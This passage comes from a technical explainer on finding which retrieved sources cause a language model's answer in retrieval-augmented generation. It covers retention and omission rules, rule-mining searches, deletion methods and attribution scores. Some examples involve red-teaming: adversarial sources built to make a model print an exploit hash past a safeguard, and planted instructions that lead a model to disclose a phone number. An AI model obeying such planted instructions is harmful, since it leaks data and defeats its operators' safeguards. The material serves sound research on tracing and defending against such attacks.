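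Calculating one kind of set from the other can also reveal a mistake. The 2020 paper's running example is a decision tree that predicts whether a user will read or skip a book. It predicts "skips" if the book is long, or if it is a short follow-up by an unknown author, and "reads" otherwise. For a short, new book by a known author, the paper gives {short, new} as the only abductive explanation. This appears to be a mistake, because {short, known author} also guarantees "reads".

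The contrastive explanations show the omission. Changing the length to long is enough to change the prediction. The only other minimal change is to both remaining features, making the book a follow-up by an unknown author. A hitting set must therefore contain the length and at least one of the other two features, so the minimal ones are {short, new} and {short, known author}. The omission doesn't affect the theorem.

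The survey *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) gives another consequence, that a feature is in some abductive explanation exactly when it is in some contrastive one. For sources, this means that the minimal retention rules, taken together, involve the same sources as the minimal flipping removals taken together. In the bridge example, these sources are A and B. C is in neither kind of set because it is irrelevant. D is also in neither, although it can stop the model from naming 1932, because a source that only ever works against an answer does not appear in either kind of set.

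To include D in the explanation, a rule has to specify both which sources are present and which are absent. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) defines such sets, called conjunctive counterfactual explanations. Each consists of features to change and features to hold fixed that together guarantee a different prediction, whatever the values of the remaining features. In the bridge example, removing B while keeping D guarantees that the model will not name 1932, with or without A and C.

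A mixed rule can also guarantee the original answer. If A is present and D is absent, the model answers 1932 in all four combinations, whether or not B and C are present. The retention rule {A, B} covers four of the six combinations that yield 1932, and this mixed rule covers the two it misses, {A} and {A, C}.

### Sufficient does not mean necessary

A retention rule establishes that a set of sources is sufficient for the output to meet a condition, but not that the set is necessary, because the output might also meet the condition without it. Two of the papers are easy to misread on this point. The 2025 paper says that both retention and omission rules identify inputs "whose presence is necessary to ensure some condition holds", and the RUBEN paper repeats this almost word for word.

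The bridge example is a counterexample. B belongs to the only minimal retention rule, but the model also outputs 1932 when B and D are both absent. In the footbridge example with S1 and S2, each source was a rule by itself, so neither was necessary. Rorseth and colleagues may have meant that each source in a minimal rule is necessary for that rule's guarantee, which is true, but another rule may give the same guarantee without that source.

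There are two useful senses in which a source can be necessary:

- It is necessary *in every combination* if the model never produces the output without it. The source is then, by itself, an omission rule for the opposite condition. A has this property and B doesn't.
- It is necessary *in the full context* if removing it by itself changes the answer. The source is then a flipping removal. A and B both have this property.

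The hitting-set result implies that a source is necessary in the full context exactly when every minimal retention rule contains it. If there is only one minimal rule, removing any one of its sources from the full context will flip the answer. If there are several, only the sources common to all of them are necessary, and there may be none.

RAGE, by Rorseth and colleagues, reports rules that go from an answer to the sources that must be present in every combination that produces it. For the bridge, RAGE would name A but not B, whereas the later retention rule names both.

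A retention rule and an omission rule can together show that a single source is both sufficient and necessary. In the Long COVID example, {S2} is a retention rule for "recommends an ineffective treatment". If {S2} is also an omission rule for "does not recommend an ineffective treatment", the model recommends an ineffective treatment if and only if S2 is present. "Recommends an effective treatment" isn't the exact opposite, because a refusal meets neither condition. In the bridge example, A is necessary in every combination but not sufficient in all of them, because D can interfere.

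The meanings of "sufficient" and "necessary" also depend on the starting point. In *Large Language Models are Demonstration Pre-Selectors for Themselves*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2025) study which worked examples to include in a prompt. They call an example sufficient if adding it turns a wrong answer into a right one, and necessary if removing it turns a right answer into a wrong one. For a given example and context, both definitions compare the same two prompts, one with the example and one without. By these definitions, B is both sufficient and necessary alongside A and D, but neither alongside A alone, because the model already answers 1932 without B. Retention rules avoid this dependence on context by requiring the result to hold in every combination.

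### What a missing rule means

The absence of a rule can also be misread. In a medical case study in the 2025 paper, the only minimal retention rule for a misinformed answer is {D2, D4}. Rorseth and colleagues conclude that neither document is individually sufficient to induce the answer, because neither forms a rule by itself. This doesn't follow if "individually" means in a prompt with no other document. The absence of a rule for {D2} shows only that at least one combination containing D2 fails to produce the answer, and the model might still produce it given D2 alone.

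In the bridge example, A behaves this way. The model names 1932 when A is the whole context but not when it is given A and D, so there is no retention rule for {A}.

Their search procedure wouldn't settle the question for D2 either. It starts from the full context and works down, and when a combination fails, it skips every subset of it, since none of them can be a rule. {D1, D2} isn't a rule because it lacks D4, so the procedure rules out {D2} without running it. This is valid when the only aim is to find retention rules, but finding out what D2 does alone takes one more call to the model.

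The size of a rule can be misread in a similar way. In RUBEN's finance example, the one minimal rule contains two sources with planted instructions. Rorseth and colleagues take this to mean that the model needs at least two such instructions to disclose the phone number. But two is the minimum that guarantees disclosure across all combinations of sources. The minimum for disclosure to occur at all is the size of the smallest set that is sufficient alone, which could be lower. The bridge answer, for example, can occur with one source but needs two for a guarantee.

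### Which kind to look for

The choice depends on what the investigator wants to know or do:

| Question | Kind of set | In the bridge example |
|---|---|---|
| What can produce this output with nothing else in the context? | Minimal set sufficient alone | {A} |
| What guarantees this output, whichever other retrieved sources are present? | Minimal retention rule | {A, B} |
| What could be removed from this prompt to change the output? | Minimal flipping removal | {A} or {B} |
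| What has to be absent for the output never to occur? | Minimal omission rule for the opposite condition | {A} |

Suppose 1932 is wrong and an operator wants to stop the model from giving it. Removing B works for this prompt, but the model will name 1932 again if the retriever later returns A without D. Removing A prevents the model from naming 1932 for every combination of the four sources. Neither kind of set accounts for new documents the retriever might return, because all the definitions cover only the sources in N.

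Readability also matters. Rorseth and colleagues argue for rules partly because there may be enough minimal counterfactual explanations to overwhelm a user, and the RUBEN paper adds that rules summarize many counterfactuals at once. Rules often do, but minimal rules can also outnumber minimal counterfactuals. Suppose an answer depends on three facts, each stated by a different pair of retrieved sources. The model needs one source for each fact, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 minimal retention rules. There are only three minimal flipping removals, each consisting of the two sources for one fact. Here the removals are easier to read, and they show directly which sources duplicate each other.

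If there is one minimal rule with five sources, there are five minimal flipping removals with one source each, and the rule is the shorter explanation. Since each kind can be calculated from the other, an investigator can find whichever is easier and report whichever is clearer. Finding a smallest hitting set is NP-hard (*Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems*, 2023), so no known method is fast in every large case. For ten sources or fewer, a program can try all the possibilities without further calls to the model.

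An investigator who can run every combination of sources doesn't need to choose in advance, because the same table of outputs gives all four kinds of set, as well as mixed rules such as "A is present and D is absent". It is worth reporting at least the minimal sets sufficient alone next to the minimal retention rules. In the bridge example, a reader who saw only {A, B} might think the model had combined two sources to work out the year. Seeing {A} as well would show that A supplies the year and that B matters because of something else in the prompt.

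## Searching every combination of a few sources

Running the model on every combination of *n* sources takes 2 to the power *n* calls. Someone who only wants the retention rules can usually find them with fewer calls, because one failed test often rules out many other sets. Rorseth and colleagues use this in two search algorithms. The Mono Rule Miner looks for either retention rules or omission rules, and the Dual Rule Miner looks for both in one pass.

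### The Mono Rule Miner

To find the retention rules, Mono starts at the top of the lattice and works down:

1. Run the model on the full context. If the output fails the condition, stop, because there are no retention rules.
2. Go down one level, to the sets with one source fewer. Skip every set that is a subset of a failed set.
3. Run the model on each remaining set. If the output meets the condition, the set is a retention rule. If not, the set has failed.
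4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a level contains no rules or there are no levels left.
5. Discard every rule that contains a smaller rule. The rest are the minimal ones.

Skipping is safe because a retention rule has to hold in every combination that contains its sources. If a set U fails, it is a counterexample to the rule for each of its subsets. The search only reaches a set after every larger set containing it has passed, so a single call with the set's own prompt is enough to confirm a rule in step 3.

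In the bridge example, the model names 1932 when A is present and either D is absent or B is present. The search for retention rules goes as follows:

| Level | Run, names 1932 | Run, doesn't name 1932 | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 sources | {A, B, C, D} | | |
| 3 sources | {A, B, C}, {A, B, D} | {A, C, D}, {B, C, D} | |
| 2 sources | {A, B} | | {A, C}, {A, D}, {B, C}, {B, D}, {C, D} |
| 1 source | | | {A}, {B}, {C}, {D} |
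| 0 sources | | | { } |

This takes 6 calls instead of 16 and finds the same minimal rule, {A, B}.

The saving depends on how early the failures occur. Mono makes all 2^n calls if every combination meets the condition, but only one if the full context fails. So when RUBEN finds no rules for a stronger model, that result is based on a single prompt.

Mono finds the largest rules first. In RUBEN, Rorseth and colleagues display each rule as soon as the search finds it. A user who stops the search early has valid rules that may include unnecessary sources.

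The search needs little memory because it decides which sets to skip using only the results from the level above. With ten sources, the largest level has 252 sets.

No search can find all the retention rules with fewer calls than Mono unless it assumes something about how the model behaves. Any search without such assumptions must run every set that is a rule, to confirm it, and every set that fails while all larger sets containing it pass, to show that it isn't a rule. Mono runs only these sets. In an early version of their experiments, Rorseth and colleagues tried all 65,536 possible patterns of passes and failures for four sources. Mono typically made only one or two more calls than there were rules.

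### How Mono differs from Apriori

The idea of skipping comes from Apriori, a method for finding groups of items that customers often buy together (Agrawal and Srikant, 1994, *Fast Algorithms for Mining Association Rules*). A group is "large" if at least a chosen share of purchases contain all of it. Every smaller group inside a large group must also be large, because a purchase that contains the whole group contains its parts.

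Apriori therefore starts with single items and combines large groups of one size into candidates of the next size. It discards a candidate if any smaller group inside it isn't large. In one example, the large groups of three are {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4}, {1, 3, 4}, {1, 3, 5} and {2, 3, 4}. Combining them gives two candidates, {1, 2, 3, 4} and {1, 3, 4, 5}. The second contains {1, 4, 5}, which isn't large, so Apriori discards {1, 3, 4, 5} without counting how often customers bought those items together.

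Mono starts with the largest set instead, because adding a source to a retention rule always gives another retention rule. A removal is safe if the remaining sources form a retention rule. If removing a set of sources is safe, removing only some of them is also safe, so Mono can build up safe removals just as Apriori builds up large groups. In the bridge example, removing C or D alone is safe, so Mono next tries removing both.

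A bigger difference is that Apriori starts with existing sales records and counts all the candidates of a given size in one pass through them. Mono has to create each record by running the model, so model calls account for almost all of its computation.

Apriori's rules also allow exceptions, as in Agrawal and Srikant's example that 98 percent of customers who buy tires and auto accessories also have their cars serviced. Such a rule may no longer hold when another item is added to its "if" part, because too few purchases may support the longer version. A retention rule has no exceptions among the retrieved sources, so a longer version is always true but redundant. It is therefore closer to a functional dependency, a strict kind of database rule that Agrawal and Srikant contrast with their own.

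### Finding both kinds of rule in one pass

To find omission rules, Mono treats each set as the sources to leave out. It starts by leaving out every source, which gives an empty context, and then leaves out fewer at each level. For the bridge example and the condition "does not name 1932", this search takes 9 calls. The eight sets that contain A all pass. {B, C, D} fails because the model names 1932 when A is its only source. The search then skips every subset of {B, C, D}.

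The Dual Rule Miner does both searches in one pass through the lattice. For each set, it may run two prompts, one with only the set's sources and one with all the others. The user supplies a condition for each type of rule, usually opposites such as "is correct" for retention rules and "is incorrect" for omission rules.

Dual can skip a set's subsets only if the set has failed in both roles. {B, C, D} fails in both, so Dual skips its seven subsets. {A, C, D} fails as a retention rule but passes as an omission rule, because leaving it out gives the model only B. Dual must therefore still visit {A, C}, {A, D} and {A}. It tracks the role in which each set has been ruled out, so it runs only the omission prompt for these three.

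The pass takes 15 tests, the same as two separate Mono searches (6 plus 9). Dual tests the prompt containing {B, C, D} twice, first as a set to keep and later as what remains when A is left out. If the program *caches* its outputs (saves them for reuse), it can look up the second result and make only 14 calls. Dual saves calls only through the cache, so two Mono searches that shared a cache would save just as many.

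Caching takes more memory because the program may have to store an output for every combination, rather than two levels of pass-or-fail results. For ten sources, that is at most 1,024 short answers, which take very little memory. Rorseth and colleagues let the user choose whether to cache, but there is hardly ever a reason to turn the cache off at this size. If a model's answers vary, caching also prevents the same prompt from giving one answer in the retention search and a different one in the omission search.

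Even with both searches, Dual never runs the model on {A, C} or {A, D}. The retention search skips a context only if a larger one doesn't give 1932, and the omission search skips one only if a smaller one does. So any context that both searches skip lies between a smaller one that gives 1932 and a larger one that doesn't. Here the smaller one is {A}, and the larger one is {A, C, D}, which doesn't give 1932 because D contradicts A.

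So when the two conditions are exact opposites, Dual can skip a combination only if adding sources to some combination undoes the answer. If the condition is monotone, Dual has to run all 2^n combinations.

### The cost for an ideal model

Suppose a model answers correctly exactly when *k* particular sources out of *n* are all in the prompt. We can then calculate how many tests each search takes.

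For retention rules, the condition is "is correct". A set is a rule if it contains all *k* needed sources. Each of the other n − k sources can be in the set or not, which gives 2^(n−k) rules, and Mono tests every one. It also tests the *k* sets that lack one needed source and nothing else, and these fail. Any other set without a needed source is a subset of one of these failures, so Mono skips it. The total is:

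retention tests = 2^(n−k) + k

For omission rules, the condition is "is incorrect". A set is a rule if it contains at least one needed source, because leaving it out then makes a correct answer impossible. Of the 2^n sets, 2^(n−k) contain no needed source, so the remaining 2^n − 2^(n−k) are rules. Mono tests only one set that fails, the set of all the unneeded sources. Leaving that set out gives the model exactly what it needs, so the answer is correct. Every other set without a needed source is a subset of this one. The total is:

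omission tests = 2^n − 2^(n−k) + 1

With ten sources, the counts are:

| Needed sources (k) | Retention tests | Omission tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 | 1 |
| 1 | 513 | 513 |
| 2 | 258 | 769 |
| 3 | 131 | 897 |
| 5 | 37 | 993 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 |

The retention search takes the most computation when few sources matter. Each irrelevant source doubles the number of rules, because the search must check that the answer stays the same with and without it. The omission search takes little computation in this case, because a correct answer from a small context rules out many sets at once.

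The two counts add up to 2^n + k + 1. An ideal model is monotone, so the searches together cover all 2^n combinations, and k + 1 prompts appear in both. Caching saves the largest share of calls when the search requires few calls to begin with. It saves 3 of 1,027 calls when the model needs two of ten sources, and 3 of 7 when there are only two sources and the model needs both.

### The efficiency experiment

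Rorseth and colleagues counted the calls on 50 HotpotQA questions that each need two documents. GPT-5 Mini answered the questions, and the search covered between 1 and 10 sources. They also ran the algorithms on 1,000 synthetic examples, where the answers don't vary randomly.

The number of calls grew exponentially with the number of sources in both settings. The synthetic examples had more omission rules than retention rules, as the formulas predict. With the real model, the order was reversed:

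| Search, ten sources | Ideal model needing two | GPT-5 Mini, average |
|---|---|---|
| Mono, retention rules | 258 | about 500 |
| Mono, omission rules | 769 | about 250 |
| Dual, both | 1,024 with caching | about 750 |

Their earlier version of the experiment gave a similar result. It used GPT-4o mini, treated sentences as sources, and had 120 questions that each needed three sentences to answer. When the sources included all three, about half of all sets were retention rules and about half omission rules. For an ideal model, the shares would be one eighth and seven eighths.

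The reversal implies that GPT-5 Mini often answered correctly without having both of the documents that the dataset marks as necessary, probably by guessing or from trained knowledge. If every retention rule for a question contained both documents, the search for those rules could take at most 258 tests. The average was 500, so for some questions at least one rule leaves out a "necessary" document. Since no question can take more than 1,024 tests, this must be true of roughly three in ten questions or more.

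The omission count is low for the same reason, as correct answers from small contexts apparently ended many of the searches early. The count would probably have been even lower if the program had run the model on the empty context instead of recording "N/A", because a correct answer there would have ended the omission search after one test.

For Dual, the average was about 750 combinations. A question with a monotone pattern of answers would require all 1,024, whether the model needed two documents, one or none. The pattern therefore wasn't monotone for at least about a quarter of the questions, meaning that some set of documents gave a correct answer and a larger set containing it gave an incorrect one.

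This doesn't prove that the added documents misled the model. Rorseth and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, to 1.0, so the same prompt could produce different answers. One unlucky answer on a large context, or one mistake by the model judge, would create the same pattern and make the search skip everything below that context. These shares of questions are also rough, because the averages are approximate.

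Running all 1,024 combinations probably makes sense for someone who wants both kinds of rule from ten sources. It takes a little over a third more calls than Dual took on average, but it also covers the contexts that Dual skips. Sources seem to interfere with each other in those contexts, and an investigator may well want to see that.

### Why the limit is about ten sources

Rorseth and colleagues treat ten sources as the limit for two reasons. Many search systems aim to return the ten most relevant documents, so ten covers a common case. They also estimate that a search over ten sources takes a few minutes, because current models can often answer such questions in less than a second.

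The estimate is reasonable for their setup. The 750 calls for Dual take about six minutes at half a second per call, and twelve and a half minutes at one second. But GPT-5 Mini ran at its lowest reasoning setting and could write no more than 100 tokens. A model that reasons for ten seconds per call would take about two hours. Each answer that fails the exact comparison also requires a call to the judge, and running each prompt several times multiplies the total time.

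Running prompts in parallel can reduce the waiting time. Two different sets of the same size are never subsets of each other, so the result for one can't cause the search to skip the other. A program can therefore test all sets of one size at once, and ten sources have only eleven possible set sizes, from zero to ten. The number of calls, and therefore the price, stays the same.

Beyond ten sources, the number of tests rises quickly. If an ideal model needs two sources, the retention search takes 8,194 tests for 15 sources and 262,146 for 20. At one call per second, the search over 20 sources would run for three days. Rorseth and colleagues expect that only a few of the retrieved sources will matter in most cases. Having fewer relevant sources reduces the tests needed when sources are tested in groups, but by the formula it increases the tests needed for an exact search for retention rules.

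They also suggest learning from later frequent-itemset methods such as Eclat and FP-growth, which reduce the work of reading a database or generating candidates. But in a search over retrieved sources, nearly all the computation is in the model calls, and Mono already makes only the calls that an exact answer requires. Searching many more than ten sources therefore requires either an assumption about the model or a weaker guarantee.

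Calculating attribution scores exactly has a similar limit. Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, use Shapley values, which average what a document contributes when added to different combinations of the others. An exact calculation for n documents takes on the order of 2^n runs, so they consider it feasible only when n is small. For larger numbers, they estimate the values from a sample of 10 × n combinations, so ten documents take 100 runs instead of 1,024. A sample can estimate an average well, but it can't confirm a retention rule, because any untested combination might be an exception.

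## Searching when there are too many sources to try every combination

Fifty sources have about 1.1 quadrillion combinations, which is too many to test, and the exact search for retention rules becomes too slow with far fewer sources. Several shortcuts need only a few dozen to a few thousand model calls, but the investigator has to assume something about the model or accept a weaker result.

Some examples below use the road bridge again. The model outputs 1932 when A is in the prompt and either B is present or D is absent. C has no effect.

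### Searching groups of sources

One way to shrink the problem is to join several sources into a block and treat the block as a single source. Rorseth and colleagues do this in a security case study in their 2025 paper. A safety researcher has written 50 adversarial sources, each designed to make a model print the exploit hash, and wants to know which combinations get past a new safeguard. The search has five steps:

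1. Put all the sources in one block and check that the model prints the hash.
2. Split each block in half.
3. Run the Mono Rule Miner on the blocks to find the minimal retention rules.
4. Discard every block that is in none of these rules.
5. Repeat from step 2 until each remaining block is a single source.

In the case study, the search ends with one rule, {D8, D44}, after at most 78 calls. This ceiling is correct if each round runs every combination of its blocks. An ideal model, which prints the hash exactly when D8 and D44 are both present, needs fewer calls, by the formula 2^(n−k) + k from the previous section:

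| Round | Blocks | Ceiling | Ideal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | one of 50 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | two of 25 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | four of 12 or 13 | 16 | 6 |
| 4 | four of 6 or 7 | 16 | 6 |
| 5 | four of 3 or 4 | 16 | 6 |
| 6 | four of 1 or 2 | 16 | 6 |
| 7 | D8, D9 and D44 | 8 | 4 |
| Total | | 78 | 33 |

The maximum is slightly higher for some other pairs. If both sources are still in blocks of two after round 6, the last round has four blocks and the total rises to 86.

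The number of calls depends mainly on how many sources are necessary. Rorseth and colleagues recommend the method when that number is small, for example ten or fewer. Even ten may be too many. If the ten necessary sources are in ten different blocks, the next split produces 20 blocks, and one round then takes 1,034 calls with an ideal model and up to about a million with a less predictable one.

The search makes fewer model calls, but it doesn't guarantee that the set it finds is a retention rule. For {D8, D44} to be a retention rule among all 50 sources, the model must print the hash with every combination of the other 48 (2^48, or about 281 trillion). The search ran only 14 different prompts that contained both sources: the full context, three new ones in each of rounds 3 to 6, and the pair by itself. It permanently discarded D13 to D37 after round 3.

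This could hide a counterexample. Suppose D20 contains a warning to ignore planted instructions, and D21 cancels the warning. The search keeps both in the same block until it discards them, so it never tests D20 without D21. It would report {D8, D44} as a rule even though adding only D20 to that set stops the model from printing the hash.

The same problem occurs in the bridge example, which has only four sources. Suppose the blocks are {A, B} and {C, D}. The model answers 1932 when given {A, B} but not when given {C, D}, so the search discards C and D. It then finds that A is enough without B, and reports {A}. But {A} isn't a retention rule, because adding D can change the answer.

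The search shows that the final set is sufficient alone, because one of the last prompts contains only those sources. The investigator can then combine the pair with random selections of the other 48 sources. If the model prints the hash in all of 59 such prompts, the investigator can be 95 percent confident that the pair works in at least 95 percent of combinations. This is similar to an anchor's guarantee. D20 would appear without D21 in about a quarter of the random prompts, so this check would almost certainly expose the problem. Rorseth and colleagues suggest rules with a minimum confidence level as future work.

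They also suggest dividing the sources into batches and searching each batch separately. This would fail here because, with batches of ten in the original order, D8 and D44 would never be in the same prompt.

### Deleting sources one at a time

A simpler method, *greedy deletion*, starts with the full context. The investigator removes one source at a time, in some order, and reruns the model after each removal. If the output still meets the condition, the source stays out. Otherwise, it goes back in. After the initial run on the full context, this takes one model call per source.

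In the bridge example, the result depends on the order:

| Step | Trying A first | Trying D first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Without A, the condition fails: keep A | Without D, it holds: drop D |
| 2 | Without B, it fails: keep B | Without A, it fails: keep A |
| 3 | Without C, it holds: drop C | Without B, it holds: drop B |
| 4 | Without D, it holds: drop D | Without C, it holds: drop C |
| Result | {A, B} | {A} |

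B matters only while D is in the prompt. When the search starts with A, it tests B before removing D, so it keeps B and doesn't test it again. A second pass would remove B and also give {A}. The first result, {A, B}, happens to be the minimal retention rule, but the method doesn't guarantee this.

If the condition is monotone, one pass is enough, because a source that is needed in a larger context is also needed in a smaller one and doesn't have to be tested again. The final set is minimal, and it is both sufficient alone and a retention rule. The order of removal can still affect which minimal set the search finds. In the footbridge example, trying to remove S1 first leaves {S2}, and trying to remove S2 first leaves {S1}, so a single pass finds only one of the two sets.

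*Delta debugging* speeds up deletion by removing several units at once. Zeller and Hildebrandt devised its main algorithm, ddmin, to cut a program's failing input down to the part that causes the failure. Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, apply it to prompts. It works as follows:

1. Divide the input into two pieces.
2. Test each piece alone. If one meets the condition, keep only that piece and return to step 1.
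3. Otherwise, leave out each piece in turn. If the rest meets the condition, drop the piece and return to step 2 with the others.
4. Otherwise, divide the input into twice as many pieces and return to step 2. Stop when each piece is a single unit and none can be dropped.

The result is *1-minimal*, meaning that the condition fails if any one unit is removed. This is the same as irreducible, so a smaller subset may still satisfy the condition. The algorithm also stops when only one unit is left, so the investigator has to test the empty context separately.

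If half of the remaining input is enough at every step, ddmin finishes in about log₂ n calls. *SkillReducer* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the number of calls as on the order of n log n. But ddmin can take on the order of n² calls when only one unit can be removed at a time, because each round may then test nearly every unit to remove one.

Alfageeh and colleagues used ddmin to shorten a 1,749-character worked example that shows a model how to turn programming requests into logical formulas. They accepted a deletion only if the model still gave the original formulas for two test requests, in both an initial test and a repeat. Across six models and two temperature settings, they removed an average of 65.3 percent of the characters, with results ranging from 38.4 percent for a Mistral model to 87.3 percent for a Llama model. The average comes from one worked example, so it is weak evidence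 about prompts in general. But the wide range suggests that the text a model needs depends heavily on the model, so an investigator should rerun the search after changing models.

Gao and colleagues shortened the descriptions that coding agents read to decide which "skill", or package of instructions, to use. They divided each description into clauses and dropped clauses as long as a model still chose the right skill from six candidates for every test query. The final descriptions were 48 percent shorter on average, although some of the reduction came from rewording the remaining clauses.

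Their definition of ddmin assumes a monotone condition, but a model's choice of skill may not be monotone. However, they check the shortened description in the actual agent and restore up to three clauses if it fails. A search through sources could work the same way, with a fast test during the search and a stricter one for the final set.

Neither experiment removed retrieved documents. The same algorithm can do this unchanged, but its results may be less reliable if documents often contradict each other. The call counts for GPT-5 Mini suggested that adding a document can undo a correct answer. A set found by deletion is therefore best reported as enough to produce the answer on its own, not as a guarantee that the answer will stay the same whenever those documents are included.

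### Searching for removals by size

RAGE, from Rorseth and colleagues, searches directly for removals that change the answer. It removes each source alone, then each pair, then each set of three, and stops when the answer changes or it reaches a maximum number of tests. Among sets of the same size, it starts with those whose sources have the highest total relevance score.

If RAGE finds a removal before it reaches the maximum, no smaller one exists, because it has already tried every smaller set. The relevance scores only affect how soon RAGE reaches the right set among those of the same size, and which one it reports if there are several.

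The user can measure relevance with the retriever's own score, which requires no access to the model, or by adding up the model's *attention* values, internal numbers that determine how much each word draws on the others. Attention may be a poor guide for some models. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared attribution methods, attention-based scores came close to the best method for Llama-3-8B but did badly for Phi-3-mini.

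Searching by size works well when removing one or two sources changes the answer. For 50 sources, trying each one takes 50 calls, and trying every pair takes another 1,225. The search takes far more calls when many sources repeat the same answer. If five of the 50 sources each give the answer, the model changes its answer only when all five are removed, so RAGE would have to try 251,175 smaller removals first, even with perfect relevance scores.

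When there are too many sources to try every combination, one can remove the highest-ranked sources cumulatively until the answer changes, and then try putting each one back. This takes far fewer model calls, about ten if the scores are perfect. Putting back any single source from the resulting set would undo the change, but a different, smaller set may also change the answer when removed.

RAGE's bottom-up search starts from an empty context and finds a smallest set of sources that is sufficient alone. In one demonstration, the question is how many times Novak Djokovic was tennis player of the year from 2010 to 2019, and each of ten documents names the winner for one year. RAGE cites the five documents for the years he won. The search must try 386 smaller combinations before it reaches any set of five, so it saves few of the 1,024 calls needed to try every combination unless the scores rank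 the right five near the top.

### From removals to candidate rules

A list of flipping removals can also be used to find candidate retention rules, by choosing sets that contain at least one source from every removal on the list (hitting sets). This only works directly if the list is complete, and a search that stops at the first flipping removal, or after testing pairs, usually misses some.

If removals are missing from the list, the candidates may be too small. Suppose the search on the bridge example stops after finding the removal {A}. The only minimal hitting set is then {A}, which isn't a retention rule. The investigator can correct this in four steps:

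1. Test the candidate {A} with different combinations of the other sources, until one fails. Here {A, D} fails.
2. Note what the failed prompt leaves out. Since it lacks B and C, {B, C} is a flipping removal.
3. Shrink the removal by putting sources back. The answer still changes when C is put back, so {B} is a minimal removal.
4. Add {B} to the list and calculate again. The new candidate is {A, B}, and all four combinations that contain it yield 1932.

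Finding a failure in step 1 may take only a few calls, but ruling one out requires testing every combination that contains the candidate. For a candidate of two sources out of 50, that is again 2^48 prompts, so the investigator would have to test a random sample of these combinations and report a confidence level.

An incomplete list of flipping removals can still rule out some retention rules. Every retention rule must share a source with every flipping removal, so no retention rule can be smaller than the smallest set that shares a source with each removal found so far. If removing a single source changes the answer, every retention rule must contain that source.

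Another way to search the 50 adversarial sources is to delete one at a time. If {D8, D44} is the only minimal rule, removing either source from the full context stops the model from printing the hash, so 50 single deletions would identify both. One more prompt would show that the pair is sufficient alone. Including the full context, this takes 52 calls, and it proves that every retention rule contains both D8 and D44, which the grouped search doesn't. But if several sources could each produce the hash, the single deletions would find nothing.

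### Using attribution scores as a guide

Attribution scores can help an investigator decide which sources to test. Cohen-Wang and colleagues calculate theirs from random removals. Their method, ContextCite, includes or leaves out each source at random and records the probability p that the model would produce its original response. After repeating this with many random combinations, it fits a linear formula:

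log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Here vᵢ is 1 if source i is in the prompt and 0 if it isn't, and the weight wᵢ is the source's score. The left side converts the probability to a scale with no upper or lower limit, which suits a linear formula better.

An ordinary fit with 98 sources needs at least 99 runs to estimate the 98 weights and the constant b. ContextCite uses LASSO, a fitting method that sets most weights to zero, and in one example 32 runs were enough for 98 sentences. Using so few runs depends on only a few sources having much influence. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that this is typical by counting the sentences whose removal changed a statement's probability by a factor of two or more.

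ContextCite was tested on three datasets and two models. Removing the sources with the highest ContextCite scores usually lowered the probability of the response at least as much as removing the sources ranked highest by the other methods, even when ContextCite used only 32 runs of the model. A malicious instruction planted in the context received the highest score more than 95 percent of the time.

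Li and colleagues, who delete one sentence at a time, report accuracy about 10.7 percent better on average than three earlier methods, including ContextCite. But they counted a result as correct if the dataset marks the top sentence as evidence, whereas Cohen-Wang and colleagues measured how much removing the top sentences affected the response. A model may use a sentence that the dataset doesn't mark, so these results don't show which method is better at finding the sentences that caused the response.

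*Shapley values* come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who cooperate. To calculate them for sources, imagine adding the sources to an empty prompt one at a time. A source's Shapley value is the average change in the output when it arrives, over all possible orders:

φ(i) = Σ [ |R|! × (n − |R| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(R and i) − v(R) ]

R is each combination of the other sources, and |R| is the number of sources in it. The value v can be the probability of the original output, or 1 if the output meets the condition and 0 if it doesn't. The factor before v is the share of orders in which exactly the sources in R come before source i.

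In the bridge example, C makes no difference, and the other three sources can be added in six orders. In five of these, adding A makes the model answer 1932. In the sixth, D, A, B, the model gives that answer only after B is added. In the order A, D, B, D undoes the answer and B restores it. The Shapley values are therefore 5/6 for A, 2/6 for B, 0 for C and −1/6 for D. D's negative value is useful because D is in none of the minimal retention rules or flipping removals. But the values don't show that B matters only when D is present.

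To save calls, researchers usually average over a sample of random orders. In *Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Nematov, Kalai and colleagues (2025) set out to compare exact values with approximations that need fewer calls, including for documents that repeat or complement each other. This matters because documents retrieved for the same question often overlap, as Randl and colleagues also point out.

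*MaxShapley* (2025) avoids rerunning the model on different combinations of sources. It divides the answer into key points, and a language model scores how well each source supports each point. The value of a combination is a weighted sum of its best support score for each point, which makes exact Shapley values easy to calculate. But the scores show which sources support the answer, not which ones caused it. The sum also can't represent a point that needs two sources together, because it counts only the best source for each point.

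### Either source or both

Like the simple score in the footbridge example, Shapley values can be the same whether either source is enough or both are needed. This happens, for example, when there are only two sources and the model can't answer without at least one of them.

Two sources each get a Shapley value of ½ whether either one is enough to produce the answer or both are needed. If either is enough, only the source added first changes the output. If both are needed, only the source added second does. Each source comes first in half of the orders and second in the other half, so the values are the same in both cases.

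| Measure for each source | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | ½ | ½ |
| Drop when removed from the full context | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Result when it is the whole context | 1 | 0 |

ContextCite's weights have the same limitation, since its formula has no term for two sources together. The other two measures in the table distinguish the cases, but each gives a source a score of 0 in one case.

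An *interaction* measures what a pair does beyond the separate effects of its members:

interaction = v(both) − v(first only) − v(second only) + v(neither)

This is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 if either source is enough and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 if both are needed. A negative interaction suggests the sources duplicate each other, and a positive one that they work together. With 50 sources, measuring the interaction of every pair within the full context takes 1,276 calls (1 for the full context, 50 for single removals and 1,225 for pairs). RAGE makes the same calls if it tests every removal of up to two sources.

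SPEX and ProxySPEX, two methods from 2025, estimate interactions among two or more units in larger inputs. They make this manageable by assuming that only a few interactions are large. These estimates can help in choosing which sources to test together, but they can't confirm a retention rule.

### Halving the context by score

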